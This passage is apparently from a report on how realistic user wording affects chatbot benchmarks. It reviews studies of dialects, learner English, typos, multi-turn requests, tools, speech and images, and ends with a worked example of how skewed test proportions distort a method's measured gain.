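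Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used it to convert three large sets of questions into six dialects: BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, SciQ, with science exam questions, and MMLU, the large multiple-choice test. They changed only the questions and left the answer options alone. They tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini. These are GPT-4o-mini's results, with the change from standard English in percentage points:

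| | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, accuracy | 87.7% | 97.7% | 71.5% |
| Chicano English | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Appalachian English | −1.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Southern English | −1.8 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| African American English | −1.8 | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| Indian English | −2.3 | −1.2 | −2.6 |
| Singaporean English | −3.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

The losses are small but go in the same direction in every cell. Pan and colleagues state in their summary that accuracy falls by up to 20%, but that figure covers only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, on the grounds that these show what it is capable of. It therefore includes correct answers that become wrong but not wrong answers that become correct.

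Rewording MMLU questions in Singaporean English lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy by 21.6 points among the questions it had previously answered correctly. Over all questions, its accuracy was 34.1% in both versions, because about 855 correct answers became wrong and about as many wrong ones became correct. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so a model at 34.1% is often guessing, and almost any change to a question will reshuffle its guesses. GPT-4o-mini guesses less, and it lost about 930 correct answers but gained only about 600. Using the stricter measure fairly would require knowing how many answers also change after a harmless edit, such as an extra space.

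Another of the paper's comparisons breaks the rule that both versions must cover the same questions. The rules for Chicano English leave many questions unchanged. The researchers excluded these questions from the Chicano English results but compared those results with standard-English accuracy on nearly the full set, which made GPT-4o-mini's loss on MMLU look like 6.1 points. On the questions that did change, its accuracy was 66.5% in standard English and 65.4% in Chicano English, so the actual loss was 1.1 points.

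The small effect of Chicano English may partly reflect how Multi-VALUE works. Harvey and colleagues note that the database lists 32 features for Chicano English, one of them pervasive, and 76 for Appalachian English, 19 of them pervasive, so the tool changes an Appalachian sentence more. In their own work, many Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals, while some Appalachian prompts changed so much that the researchers judged the meaning to be different and regenerated them. A ranking of dialects by lost accuracy therefore partly reflects how much the tool changes the text for each dialect.

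The rules are separate, so researchers can test them one at a time. Dropping "the" rarely lowered scores. Replacing "there" with "it", as in "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", lowered scores by 3.1 points on the questions where it was possible. Using "y'all" for "you" lowered them by 1.3 points, and leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun by 1.0. On questions that the models had answered correctly in standard English, each of the last three rules alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss that a whole dialect caused. A developer might therefore improve results for several dialects by training on a few constructions.

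### One missing word in a shopping assistant

Most answers from Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus failed after an omission similar to the dropped "is" that caused a loss of only one point. Harvey and colleagues collected questions that Amazon had suggested or reported from customers, and converted them into five dialects. They typed each version in four ways: with normal spelling, in lower case, in lower case without punctuation, and with typing errors as well. This gave 720 prompts, or 30 for each combination of dialect and format. They entered the prompts by hand in the mobile app and judged whether each answer was wrong and whether it contained a request for clarification or a claim that Rufus lacked information.

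Customers can open Rufus on the page of a particular product, such as a jacket. When the researchers asked "Is this jacket machine washable?" or a similar question there, Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When the question lacked "is", as it often would in African American or Singaporean English, Rufus failed in 25 of 36 cases (69%). It searched for other products instead of answering the question.

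A likely reason is that "this jacket machine washable" looks like a search query, and Rufus has to classify a message as a question or a search before answering it. A multiple-choice test doesn't involve that step. The same small change in wording can therefore be harmless in one task form and serious in another, and testing dialects on exam questions would not have revealed this problem to Amazon. The 144 prompts in this comparison are variants of far fewer questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap of 63 points is too large to be due to a few odd questions.

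The researchers also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. On identical prompts, the copy and the original matched more than 90% of the time in whether they expressed uncertainty. However, the copy had no access to Amazon's catalog, so the researchers could not judge whether its answers were correct, and testing it could not have revealed the fault with the missing "is". This is a reason for a phone company to test its finished chatbot, and not only the language model inside it, with its customers' wording.

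### Learners' English and typing errors

Dialect speakers follow the grammar of their own variety, while people who are still learning English change the wording in other ways and often make typing errors too. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both learners' English and typing errors in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. Their study is especially relevant here because it includes MT-Bench and the AlpacaFarm prompts that AlpacaEval also uses.

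They used one program to rewrite prompts as beginners with eight different native languages might phrase them. Another program added typing errors based on the layout of a keyboard, at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The models were ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. These are the accuracies on MMLU, averaged over the eight native languages where learners' English is involved:

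| | Standard English | Learners' English | Typing errors (0.7) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 70.4% | 80.8% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 67.2% | 77.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 48.6% | 50.1% | 42.2% |

ChatGPT-5.2's score fell 15 points when questions were rewritten in learners' English, about five times as much as GPT-4o-mini's score fell with Singaporean English on the same benchmark. The rewriting may explain much of the difference. The program imitates only the lowest level of proficiency and changes word choice as well as grammar. MMLU questions often depend on a technical term, and replacing it with a simpler word can remove information needed to answer. Liu and colleagues rely on the claim that the tool preserves meaning and report no check of their own. A program that adds typing errors could also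 change the meaning of a request, for example by turning the phone customer's 84 dollars into 48.

**Do the losses add up?** To see whether learners' English and typing errors make each other worse, the researchers compare the sum of the two separate losses with the loss from both together:

$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{learner}} + \Delta_{\text{typo}}) - \Delta_{\text{both}}$$

If $\delta$ is positive, the combination does less harm than the sum of the separate effects. They report values of $\delta$ on MMLU of 0.004 for Qwen, 0.013 for DeepSeek, 0.108 for ChatGPT-5.2 and 0.112 for Llama, and conclude that the effects overlap strongly for the last two.

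The reported accuracies do not support this. For ChatGPT-5.2 at the highest error rate, the separate losses are 15.3 and 4.9 points and the combined loss is 19.7, so $\delta$ is only about 0.005. For Llama, $\delta$ depends on its accuracy in standard English, which is suspicious because it is identical to Qwen's to the decimal. The lightest typing errors supposedly lower that accuracy by 10.5 points, yet they lower Llama's accuracy in learners' English by less than one point. If Llama's true accuracy in standard English were about 60%, its $\delta$ would be roughly 0.02, and the combined loss would nearly equal the sum of the separate losses for all four models.

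**Open-ended prompts.** On the chat-style benchmarks, learners' English and typing errors affected some models more than others, enough to change comparisons between them. The table shows results for the two strongest models. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as a required length. GPT-4o judged the answers on the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Wording | ChatGPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | ChatGPT's lead |
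|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, average score | Standard | 4.40 | 4.11 | 0.29 |
| | Learners' English | 3.93 | 3.92 | 0.01 |
| | Typing errors (0.7) | 4.18 | 3.87 | 0.31 |
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | Standard | 92.2% | 79.2% | 13.0 points |
| | Learners' English | 85.8% | 69.8% | 16.0 points |
| | Typing errors (0.7) | 91.4% | 71.1% | 20.3 points |
| IFEval, share passed | Standard | 78.4% | 74.7% | 3.7 points |
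| | Learners' English | 64.3% | 74.1% | −9.8 points |
| | Typing errors (0.7) | 52.9% | 55.5% | −2.6 points |

When prompts are written in learners' English, ChatGPT loses its lead on MT-Bench, extends it on AlpacaFarm and falls clearly behind on IFEval. An evaluator who used only standard English would have recommended ChatGPT on all three. This is the strongest evidence among these studies that polished prompts can mislead people choosing between models.

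Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for these comparisons, even though MT-Bench has only 80 questions and the models answered with considerable randomness. They also don't report whether GPT-4o was given the original prompt or the altered one when it judged the answers. If it was given the altered one, it might have misread a garbled request and marked down a good answer. On IFEval, a typing error can corrupt what the program checks for. If the prompt asks for a letter that contains the word "refund" but spells it "refnud", a model that copies the misspelling follows the instruction as written but fails the check.

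At the highest rate, the prompts contain far more errors than most people make, so those results show how extreme wording can affect a model. The lower rates are more realistic, and typing errors at a rate of 0.1 lowered ChatGPT-5.2's MMLU score by less than one point.

### When the wording of an instruction matters little

Translation provides some contrary evidence. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) added the kinds of mistakes users make to four prompts that professional systems had used: misspellings, phonetic spellings, a learner's simplified phrases, and casual shorthand such as "pls". Six models then translated 500 passages for each of three language pairs.

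Only the instruction contained mistakes. The text to translate and the names of the languages stayed intact. The researchers measured how far each damaged instruction was from the original and correlated this with the quality of the translations:

| Type of mistake | Correlation between similarity to the original prompt and translation quality |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.77 |
| Phonetic spelling | 0.75 |
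| Casual wording with misspellings | 0.65 |
| Misspellings | 0.49 |
| Learner's phrases with misspellings | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | 0.44 |
| Learner's phrases | 0.18 |

A high correlation means quality fell steadily as the instruction moved away from the original, though it doesn't show by how much. Misspellings consistently lowered quality, while simplified phrases did little harm. For one of the four prompts, the correlation for learner's phrases was −0.67, so translations tended to improve as the phrases moved further from the original. That prompt performed poorly to begin with, and simpler wording may have helped.

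The choice among the four original prompts affected quality more than most realistic mistakes did. A good prompt with a few mistakes could beat a poor prompt without any. The best prompt for one model could also be the worst for another. An evaluator who uses the same prompt for every model may therefore favor some of them, even if the prompt contains no mistakes.

Some of the measured drop in quality came from the scoring method. When Schmidtová and colleagues read the worst-scoring outputs, they found that the translations had often changed little, but the models had added other text, such as a repeat of the source sentence or an explanation of their word choice. The automatic measure penalizes these additions, though a person could skip them. GPT-4o-mini added less text than the other models, and its lower scores more often meant a worse translation.

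Some models even translated correctly when random errors had made the instruction unreadable to people. The prompt still contained two language names and a sentence in one of those languages, which is enough to guess the task. This probably explains why the errors did so much less harm than learners' English did on MMLU. A damaged instruction does little harm if the rest of the prompt shows what the user wants. A phone customer who misspells "write a letter" but pastes in the bill would probably get a good letter, while one who garbles the cancellation date might not, because the date appears nowhere else in the message.

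### How people write to chatbots

All these experiments use artificial changes, but real messages to chatbots also differ from other writing. Companies often train and test customer service chatbots on old conversations with human staff. *Mind the Gap* compares the messages customers send to human agents with those they send to a chatbot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

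Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary than messages to chatbots. The two groups did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were. Customers apparently drop the "please" and the full sentences with a chatbot but still include the facts. The two groups of messages may come from different people, and a model's ratings are only approximate, but the pattern suggests that a realistic hurried version of the complaint would be less polite and less grammatical and still mention the 84 dollars, June and May. A version with every second word misspelled would be further from what the study found.

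The researchers also tried rewriting all the messages to human agents in an elaborate, formal style before fine-tuning their model on them. This lowered its accuracy at recognizing intents in real chatbot messages by 1.8%. Training on the originals, the terse versions described earlier and the formal versions together raised it by 2.9% compared with the originals alone. All these changes are relative because the company did not release the actual accuracies.

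Variety of style could explain the gain, but so could size, since combining three versions of 13,000 messages gives the model about three times as many examples. Training on a mixed set of only 13,000 could have separated the two explanations. The make-up of the combined set is also unclear, because its average grammar score is 35.3% above that of the original messages, while an equal mixture of the three versions would be only about 14% above.

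Another experiment left the model unchanged and used Claude to rewrite its input, so that untidy customer messages resembled messages to human agents. Accuracy fell by 1.9%, possibly because rewriting removed small clues to what the customer wanted. A benchmark designer who corrects users' prompts before adding them to a test may lose the same clues.

### Prompts in other languages

Translating a prompt also changes its wording while keeping its content. An evaluator can translate 500 English prompts into French, give the same model both versions, and calculate the loss as before. This shows whether the model can do in French what it does in English. The same precautions apply, because a translator can lose a fact or tidy up a careless message, as the crowdworkers did with the tweets.

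Scoring needs extra care because models sometimes answer in the wrong language. Schmidtová and colleagues found that this happened more often as the instructions contained more errors. One of the measures they used can still give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian. An LLM judge that ignores the language of the answer would make the same mistake, and might give a high score to a well-written English letter meant for a French customer.

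However, translated prompts do not show what French speakers ask for, because they keep the original mix of requests. They cannot reveal differences like those between the Chinese and English cases in URS, the benchmark built from user-submitted conversations.

A prompt's content may also be specific to one country. A French customer who disputes a bill has different rights from an American one, writes to a different kind of company and expects a different form of address. If the translator keeps the American details, the prompt is in French but describes a situation few French customers face. If the translator replaces them with French ones, the prompt is more realistic, but the two versions are no longer the same task, and a lower score on the French version may mean that the model is less accurate about French consumer law.

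Comparing languages requires translated prompts, while measuring how well a chatbot serves French customers requires prompts that French customers wrote. Most well-known chat benchmarks are entirely in English and provide neither.

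## Conversations, tools, speech and images

Rewording a prompt leaves the form of the exchange and the medium unchanged. Most experiments on wording use one complete typed request, which the model answers once. Users also explain what they want in stages, correct the model, change their minds, have it operate other software, dictate their messages and send photographs. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard leave out nearly all of this, and MT-Bench and WildBench add only some longer conversations.

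### What benchmarks score about an exchange

In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues at the University of Oxford published *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, an audit of which parts of the exchange between user and model are scored by common benchmarks. They began with ten benchmarks and JudgeBench, a test of LLM judges that served as a control, and later added five more benchmarks. Two trained coders from outside the group rated each benchmark on eight dimensions, giving a 0 if it doesn't evaluate the dimension, a 1 if it does so partly or incidentally, and a 2 if it measures the dimension explicitly.

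| Dimension | What the benchmark would have to evaluate | Chatbot Arena | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear requests | Whether the model clarifies what the user left open | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Control over the process | Whether the user can influence how the model does the task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help with checking | Whether the answer helps the user verify it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory | Whether the model keeps track of earlier messages | 1 | 0 | 1 |
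| Shared understanding | Whether the model maintains it and repairs it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair | How much work the user has to do to correct problems | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal context | Whether the model takes facts about this user into account | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Realistic workflow | Whether the task resembles real work, with its rules and responsibilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether a model helps users check its answer, for example by citing sources or stating how certain it is. Only τ-bench, which tests a model as a customer service agent with tools and company rules, got any credit for user control over the process, receiving a 1.

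A zero means a benchmark has no score for a property, but the property may still influence the result. Suppose one model adds a note to its letter to the phone company, listing the claims the customer should check before sending it. A Chatbot Arena visitor might vote for that letter because of the note, but the vote wouldn't record the reason, so Chatbot Arena gets a zero.

The two coders agreed well, with a kappa of 0.87 over all 128 scores, though it was only 0.58 for unclear requests. High agreement shows that they applied the rubric in the same way, but it is no evidence that these eight dimensions are the right ones. The audit is part of a position paper, and its rubric reflects that position, with three of the dimensions drawing on the group's own earlier studies. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that a rubric from another research tradition would produce a different audit.

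They also claim that what a benchmark measures depends on how it is built, not where its data comes from. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, but it gets a 1 on only one dimension, while Chatbot Arena gets a 1 on four. Arena-Hard's designers kept only single-turn conversations, so users' follow-up messages could not affect the score. WildBench keeps up to five turns but scores only the last answer, so it gets a 1 for memory. MT-Bench gets a 2, even though its designers made up the prompts.

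The comparison shows that constructing a test set can discard material that was in the source. It can't fill gaps in the source, though. WildChat contains only text, so no selection of its conversations would include a photograph of a phone bill.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether scoring the missing properties would distinguish models. They gave three models four different sets of instructions and had coders rate 180 conversations, 15 for each combination of model and instructions. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's average rating for such help from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o, a much older model, stayed at 0.33. The samples are small, but a benchmark that scored help with checking would clearly have separated these two models.

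### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often leave out details at first and supply them later. To measure how this affects a model's answers, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. They turned one arithmetic problem into an opening question about how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, followed by four messages with facts such as how many snowballs he makes per hour and how many melt.

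A second model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as the user. It revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best and rewording it slightly. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so the tested model could make several attempts. For comparison, each tested model also received the original instruction in one message and, in a separate test, all the pieces as a list in one message. The list test shows whether splitting the instruction lost information.

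Fifteen models completed every version ten times. With the list, they achieved about 95% of their original scores on average. When the pieces arrived one by one, they achieved 61%, a loss of 39%. These are the average scores, out of 100, of two of the strongest models:

| Task | GPT-4.1, one message | GPT-4.1, in pieces | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one message | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
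| Python functions | 96.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Commands for other software | 94.7 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| Summaries of about 20 documents | 26.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 |

The loss differs enough between models to change which one looks better, so testing only complete instructions can miss large gaps between them. On commands for other software, Gemini leads the other large model by 3 points with complete instructions but trails it by 27 when the instructions arrive in pieces. It also falls behind the far smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 45.5. On captions, the two large models are nearly tied with complete instructions, and Gemini leads by 18 points when the instructions arrive in pieces.

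The summary task is also an exception to one of the Oxford findings, because its score includes citation accuracy, and citations help a reader check a summary. The Oxford sample didn't include this benchmark.

Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to unreliability. For each instruction, they take the scores $S$ from the ten runs and calculate

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

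where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. They call $A$ aptitude and $U$ unreliability. When instructions arrived in pieces instead of all at once, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

On four of the six tasks, though, an answer is either right or wrong. If a model succeeds on an instruction in two to eight of ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability on that instruction are both 100. Aptitude is lower only on instructions where the model almost never succeeds. The result therefore means that the failures are spread over many instructions, most of which the same model can solve in another attempt. Minimizing the randomness in the models' word choice barely helped, because one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

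The models tended to propose a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then hold on to them. In one variant of the experiment, the simulated user repeated everything in a single message after the last piece. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the list alone, 59.1 with separate pieces and 76.6 with the repetition at the end. Repeating the facts thus recovered a little over half of the loss. Since the last message contained all the information, the earlier part of the conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, must have caused the rest.

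Splitting a task does not hurt performance if the model can handle each part separately. When the researchers sent a German document for translation two sentences at a time, the two models they tested did about as well as with the whole document. They classed MT-Bench with tasks of this kind because its second prompt follows from the first but is a complete request. MT-Bench's top mark for memory in the Oxford audit therefore does not mean that it tests requests that arrive in pieces.

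Few people reveal exactly one fact per message, but the loss appeared even when the researchers split instructions into only two pieces. They believe real conversations go worse than their simulated ones, since real users can be confused or give up. Real conversations could also go better, because a phone customer who sees the wrong amount in a letter will probably point it out, while the simulated user went on to the next fact.

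### Do newer models still lose track?

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team on newer models, published in February 2026. The average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the 39% is relative to the original instructions, while the article compares pieces with the list. Relative to the list, the first study's loss was about 36%.

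Training can apparently remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to respond to a request given in pieces over a conversation as they already did to the complete request, and concluded that the gap between the two can largely be closed. The paper notes that the available test has only about 100 instructions per task, and that the pieces only add information and never withdraw any.

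In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which the user adds requirements along the way, such as a keyword that must appear a certain number of times. The last answer has to meet all of them. In the tasks that a program can check, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 48.4% of the time, and the average was 25.1%. The number of requirements caused the difficulty. With three, most models succeeded only about a third as often as with one. The length of the conversation, from four to ten user messages, had no detectable effect, and models violated early requirements no more often than recent ones.

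Differences between the two designs could explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier answers in advance with strong models, as WildBench does with GPT-4's, and every tested model continues from the same text. This makes the comparison between models cleaner, but it removes the fault that Laban and colleagues were looking for, because a model that would have guessed wrongly in its second answer never has to continue from that guess. Also, the shortest conversations with program-checked requirements in Xu and colleagues' test have four user messages, so a loss that occurs between one message and two would not show up as an effect of length.

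Scoring is more complicated for *COMPLEXIF*'s other set of tasks, which has requirements such as a tone or an audience. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on these tasks, but it had also written the conversations, confirmed that they were solvable and served as one of the three judges.

### Corrections and changes of mind

The phone customer might first ask for the letter to demand compensation and then decide against it, so the model has to ignore the earlier request. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compares conversations in which users clarify, reject or revise a request with matched single-message versions. The newest models did worse in the conversations, and the gap could persist or grow as the conversations went on. A typical mistake was to treat withdrawn content as if it still applied, which here would mean writing a letter that still demands compensation.

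Remembering what a user said and keeping track of later changes seem to be different skills. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which divides conversations into six kinds of demand, Gemini 3.1 Pro was strong at remembering requirements, but after a user had changed a price several times, it reported one of the old prices. Scores for this kind of task ranged from 19.6% to 90.0% across models. Four models each led on at least one of the six kinds, so a single score for conversation would hide differences in what each model does well.

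*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real follow-up questions from exchanges with patients. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-up, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. Follow-up questions may be harder in themselves, so the conversation may not have caused the whole drop. Whatever the cause, the smaller lead matters to a developer whose users are patients.

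### Tools and simulated users

When a model uses tools, the evaluator must also provide the tools, a way for the model to report that it has finished, and usually a simulated user. Each of these can affect the score. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests models with tools on an opening request and two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-ups. GPT-5.4-mini started lower, at 57.6%, and lost only 2.1 points.

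The researchers warn against attributing these losses to conversation. Two problems unrelated to the choice of prompts can lower the scores. First, their LLM judge isn't shown what the tools returned during earlier requests. If a model found the phone customer's cancellation date in an email during the first request and reused it in the second, the judge could wrongly treat the date as invented. Second, GPT-OSS lost points partly because in 56.1% of its conversations it typed its answer without giving the command that closes the task.

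A simulated user can also make the test too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people, and the simulated customers rated the agents more favorably. This supports Laban and colleagues' suspicion that real conversations go worse, although Laban's simulated user followed a much stricter script.

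### Speech

A dictated request reaches most language models as text, after speech recognition software has transcribed it. It can differ from a typed request because people phrase things differently when they talk and because the software makes mistakes. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, August 2026) mainly studies the difference in phrasing. It reports results for five small open models on six benchmarks, with up to 200 questions from each.

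A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote each written question twice, as somebody might say it in casual conversation and in a prepared talk. The study used no recorded speech. The tested models then answered the original and rewritten questions. The table gives average accuracy on the originals and the change, in percentage points, on the rewritten versions.

| Benchmark | Original | Spoken-casual | Spoken-formal |
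|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 71.8% | −5.7 | −2.6 |
| GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic) | 67.9% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| GSM1k (arithmetic) | 65.1% | −5.1 | −2.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 69.9% | −6.2 | −1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, science) | 32.6% | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice, common errors) | 58.6% | −4.1 | −1.2 |

Casual speech lowered scores by 4.6 points on average, and formal speech by 2.5. Hu and colleagues give the relative losses as 7.4% and 4.1%. The effect varied a lot between models, especially in programming, where the standard deviation for casual speech was 7.7 points.

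Since there was no audio, speech recognition errors can't have caused these losses. The losses come from the change of register and any damage the rewriting did. To estimate that damage, the researchers had an LLM judge pick out the rewritten questions that kept their original meaning. On those alone, the relative losses were nearly the same, at 7.0% and 3.7%.

Adding hesitations such as "um" to the original questions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but deleting them from the casual versions did not improve it. The sentence structure of casual speech seems to be a larger problem than the hesitations.

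The researchers imitated some features of transcripts separately. The relative loss was 2.7% without capitals and punctuation, 2.0% with numbers written as words, and 0.4% with some words replaced by homophones. But they replaced at most three words per question, and real software also has to deal with accents, background noise and unusual names. If the software turns the customer's "May" into "March", the letter will be wrong however well the model handles casual speech. To measure the effect of recognition errors, an evaluator has to record people, then compare the model's scores on the software's transcript and on a correct one. The difference between the scores on the correct transcript and on a written version is the effect of register.

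Some dictation tools add a third source of trouble by rewriting what the user said. Compressing questions into brief textbook language caused a relative loss of 24.1%, far more than anything else in the study. The loss fell to 14.9% on questions whose meaning the judge considered unchanged, so lost information accounts for part of it. The 14.9% figure is uncertain because selecting questions this way can apparently distort results. It raised the loss from 3.0% to 23.3% for a harmless control that only swapped the order of question and context. A better model than Qwen2.5-7B would probably compress questions with less damage.

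The form of the task matters here too. In arithmetic and programming, the spoken versions lowered scores by 6 to 7 points more than typing errors did, while on multiple-choice questions the two did not differ. The compressed version accounts for about half of this gap in arithmetic and about a fifth in programming. Without it, the gap is still 3 to 5 points, so a test made up of multiple-choice questions would misrepresent how much dictation lowers scores. Letting models reason before answering almost eliminated the effect of typing errors but did not change the effect of the two spoken registers.

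### Images

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024), from the operators of Chatbot Arena, is the largest collection of requests with images in this literature. It contains 230,000 conversations in which visitors to the site uploaded a picture between February and September 2024. The conversations come from about 73,000 users and span 138 languages. In 30,000 of them, the visitor compared two anonymous models and voted.

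In many of these conversations, the text makes no sense without the picture. One visitor uploaded a picture of a tilted street sign and asked "What is written?" Another sent a map and asked which line connects two towns. Others asked for help with photographed homework, handwriting, circuit diagrams or web page designs, or for an explanation of a joke. Most requests required reading text in the image. The actual share is probably higher, because the labeling model missed almost a quarter of the requests that a larger model identified as requiring this.

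A text benchmark can include the words on a phone bill, but it can't test whether the model finds the 84-dollar charge in a photo of a crumpled, badly lit page. Replacing the photo with a written description would do the hard part of the task for the model.

Visitors to the site who chose a particular model to chat with sent more homework and diagrams than those who compared two models, who sent more jokes, creative writing and requests to describe a picture. Chou and colleagues suspect that the first group wanted free help with everyday tasks. The votes come only from the second group, so the ranking gives less weight to practical requests.

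The kind of request also affects how much votes depend on presentation. Answer length influenced votes more than twice as strongly for picture descriptions as for homework. Visitors rated both answers as bad in 11% of description comparisons and 31% of homework comparisons. People apparently choose the longer description when both are acceptable. InternVL2-26B, an open model that writes long answers, ranked seventh of 17 on descriptions and eleventh on homework. Part of that difference comes from how people judge the answers rather than from how well the model interprets images.

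The collection also has gaps. Visitors could use only one image per conversation, and the researchers say medicine, geography and help for people with poor sight are underrepresented. They also used software to remove images with faces or identifying details. It would probably have removed a phone bill showing the customer's name and address, so even 230,000 conversations with images may contain few examples of what the phone company's customers send.

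The researchers narrowed the collection further to make VisionArena-Bench, choosing 500 prompts from across the topics but only from single-turn English conversations. They couldn't check the quality of other languages, and they wanted to exclude messages in which users corrected a model. The benchmark's ranking of 16 models still had a correlation of 0.973 with the site's own, but this doesn't show how models rank in individual languages. InternVL2-26B ranked eighth among visitors who wrote in English, fourth among those writing in Chinese and fourteenth among those writing in Russian.

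## How a narrow test set inflates the measured gain of a method

A fine-tuned model can be better than its predecessor at writing letters and no better at reading photographed bills. Its average improvement on a benchmark can therefore differ from the average improvement users see, because users send a different mix of requests. The gap depends on how common each kind of request is in each mix and how much the method helps with it, so an evaluator can calculate the gap or at least put limits on it.

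### The error from wrong proportions

Let $p_k$ be the share of slice $k$ in the target population and $q_k$ its share in the evaluation suite. Let $d_k$ be the method's gain on that slice, meaning the win rate after fine-tuning minus the win rate before, against the same reference model. With a perfect judge and so many prompts that chance plays no part,

$$G_{\text{suite}} = \sum_k q_k d_k, \qquad G_{\text{target}} = \sum_k p_k d_k, \qquad \text{error} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\, d_k$$

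Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the differences $q_k - p_k$ add up to 0. If the gain is the same on every slice, the error is therefore zero, however narrow the suite is. If gains differ between slices, the suite overstates the gain when it has too many prompts of the kinds that the method helps most, and understates it when it has too few.

Suppose the phone company's customers ask for four things, but its test suite covers only two of them. The company fine-tunes its chatbot on typed letters and answers. The chatbot gets no better at reading photographs, and it gets worse at filing disputes because it now tends to write a letter when it should fill in the form.

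| Request | Share of customers ($p_k$) | Share of suite ($q_k$) | Gain in points ($d_k$) | Contribution to target gain | Contribution to suite gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a letter | 0.4 | 0.8 | 10 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Say whether to pay | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Read a photographed bill | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| File the dispute with tools | 0.1 | 0 | −6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 4.6 | 8.8 |

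The suite shows a gain of 8.8 points, almost twice the 4.6 points that customers get. Most of the 4.2-point error comes from the suite having too many letters, and only 0.6 points come from leaving out the one task that got worse.

A different narrow suite would have understated the gain. If half its prompts were questions about whether to pay and the other half contained photos of bills, the measured gain would be 2 points. Similarly, Arena-Hard has many coding prompts, so it could understate the value of a method that mainly improves everyday writing.

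The error can also lead a developer to pick the worse of two methods. Suppose a second method adds 6 points on every slice. The first method would look better on the original suite, where it adds 8.8 points, but it would add only 4.6 points for customers.

An evaluator who doesn't know the individual gains can still limit the error with a rough idea of their range:

$$|\text{error}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - p_k| \times (d_{\max} - d_{\min})$$

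The first factor is the share of prompts that would have to move to another slice to correct the proportions. In the example, this share is 0.4 and the gains span 16 points, so the error is at most 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 points.

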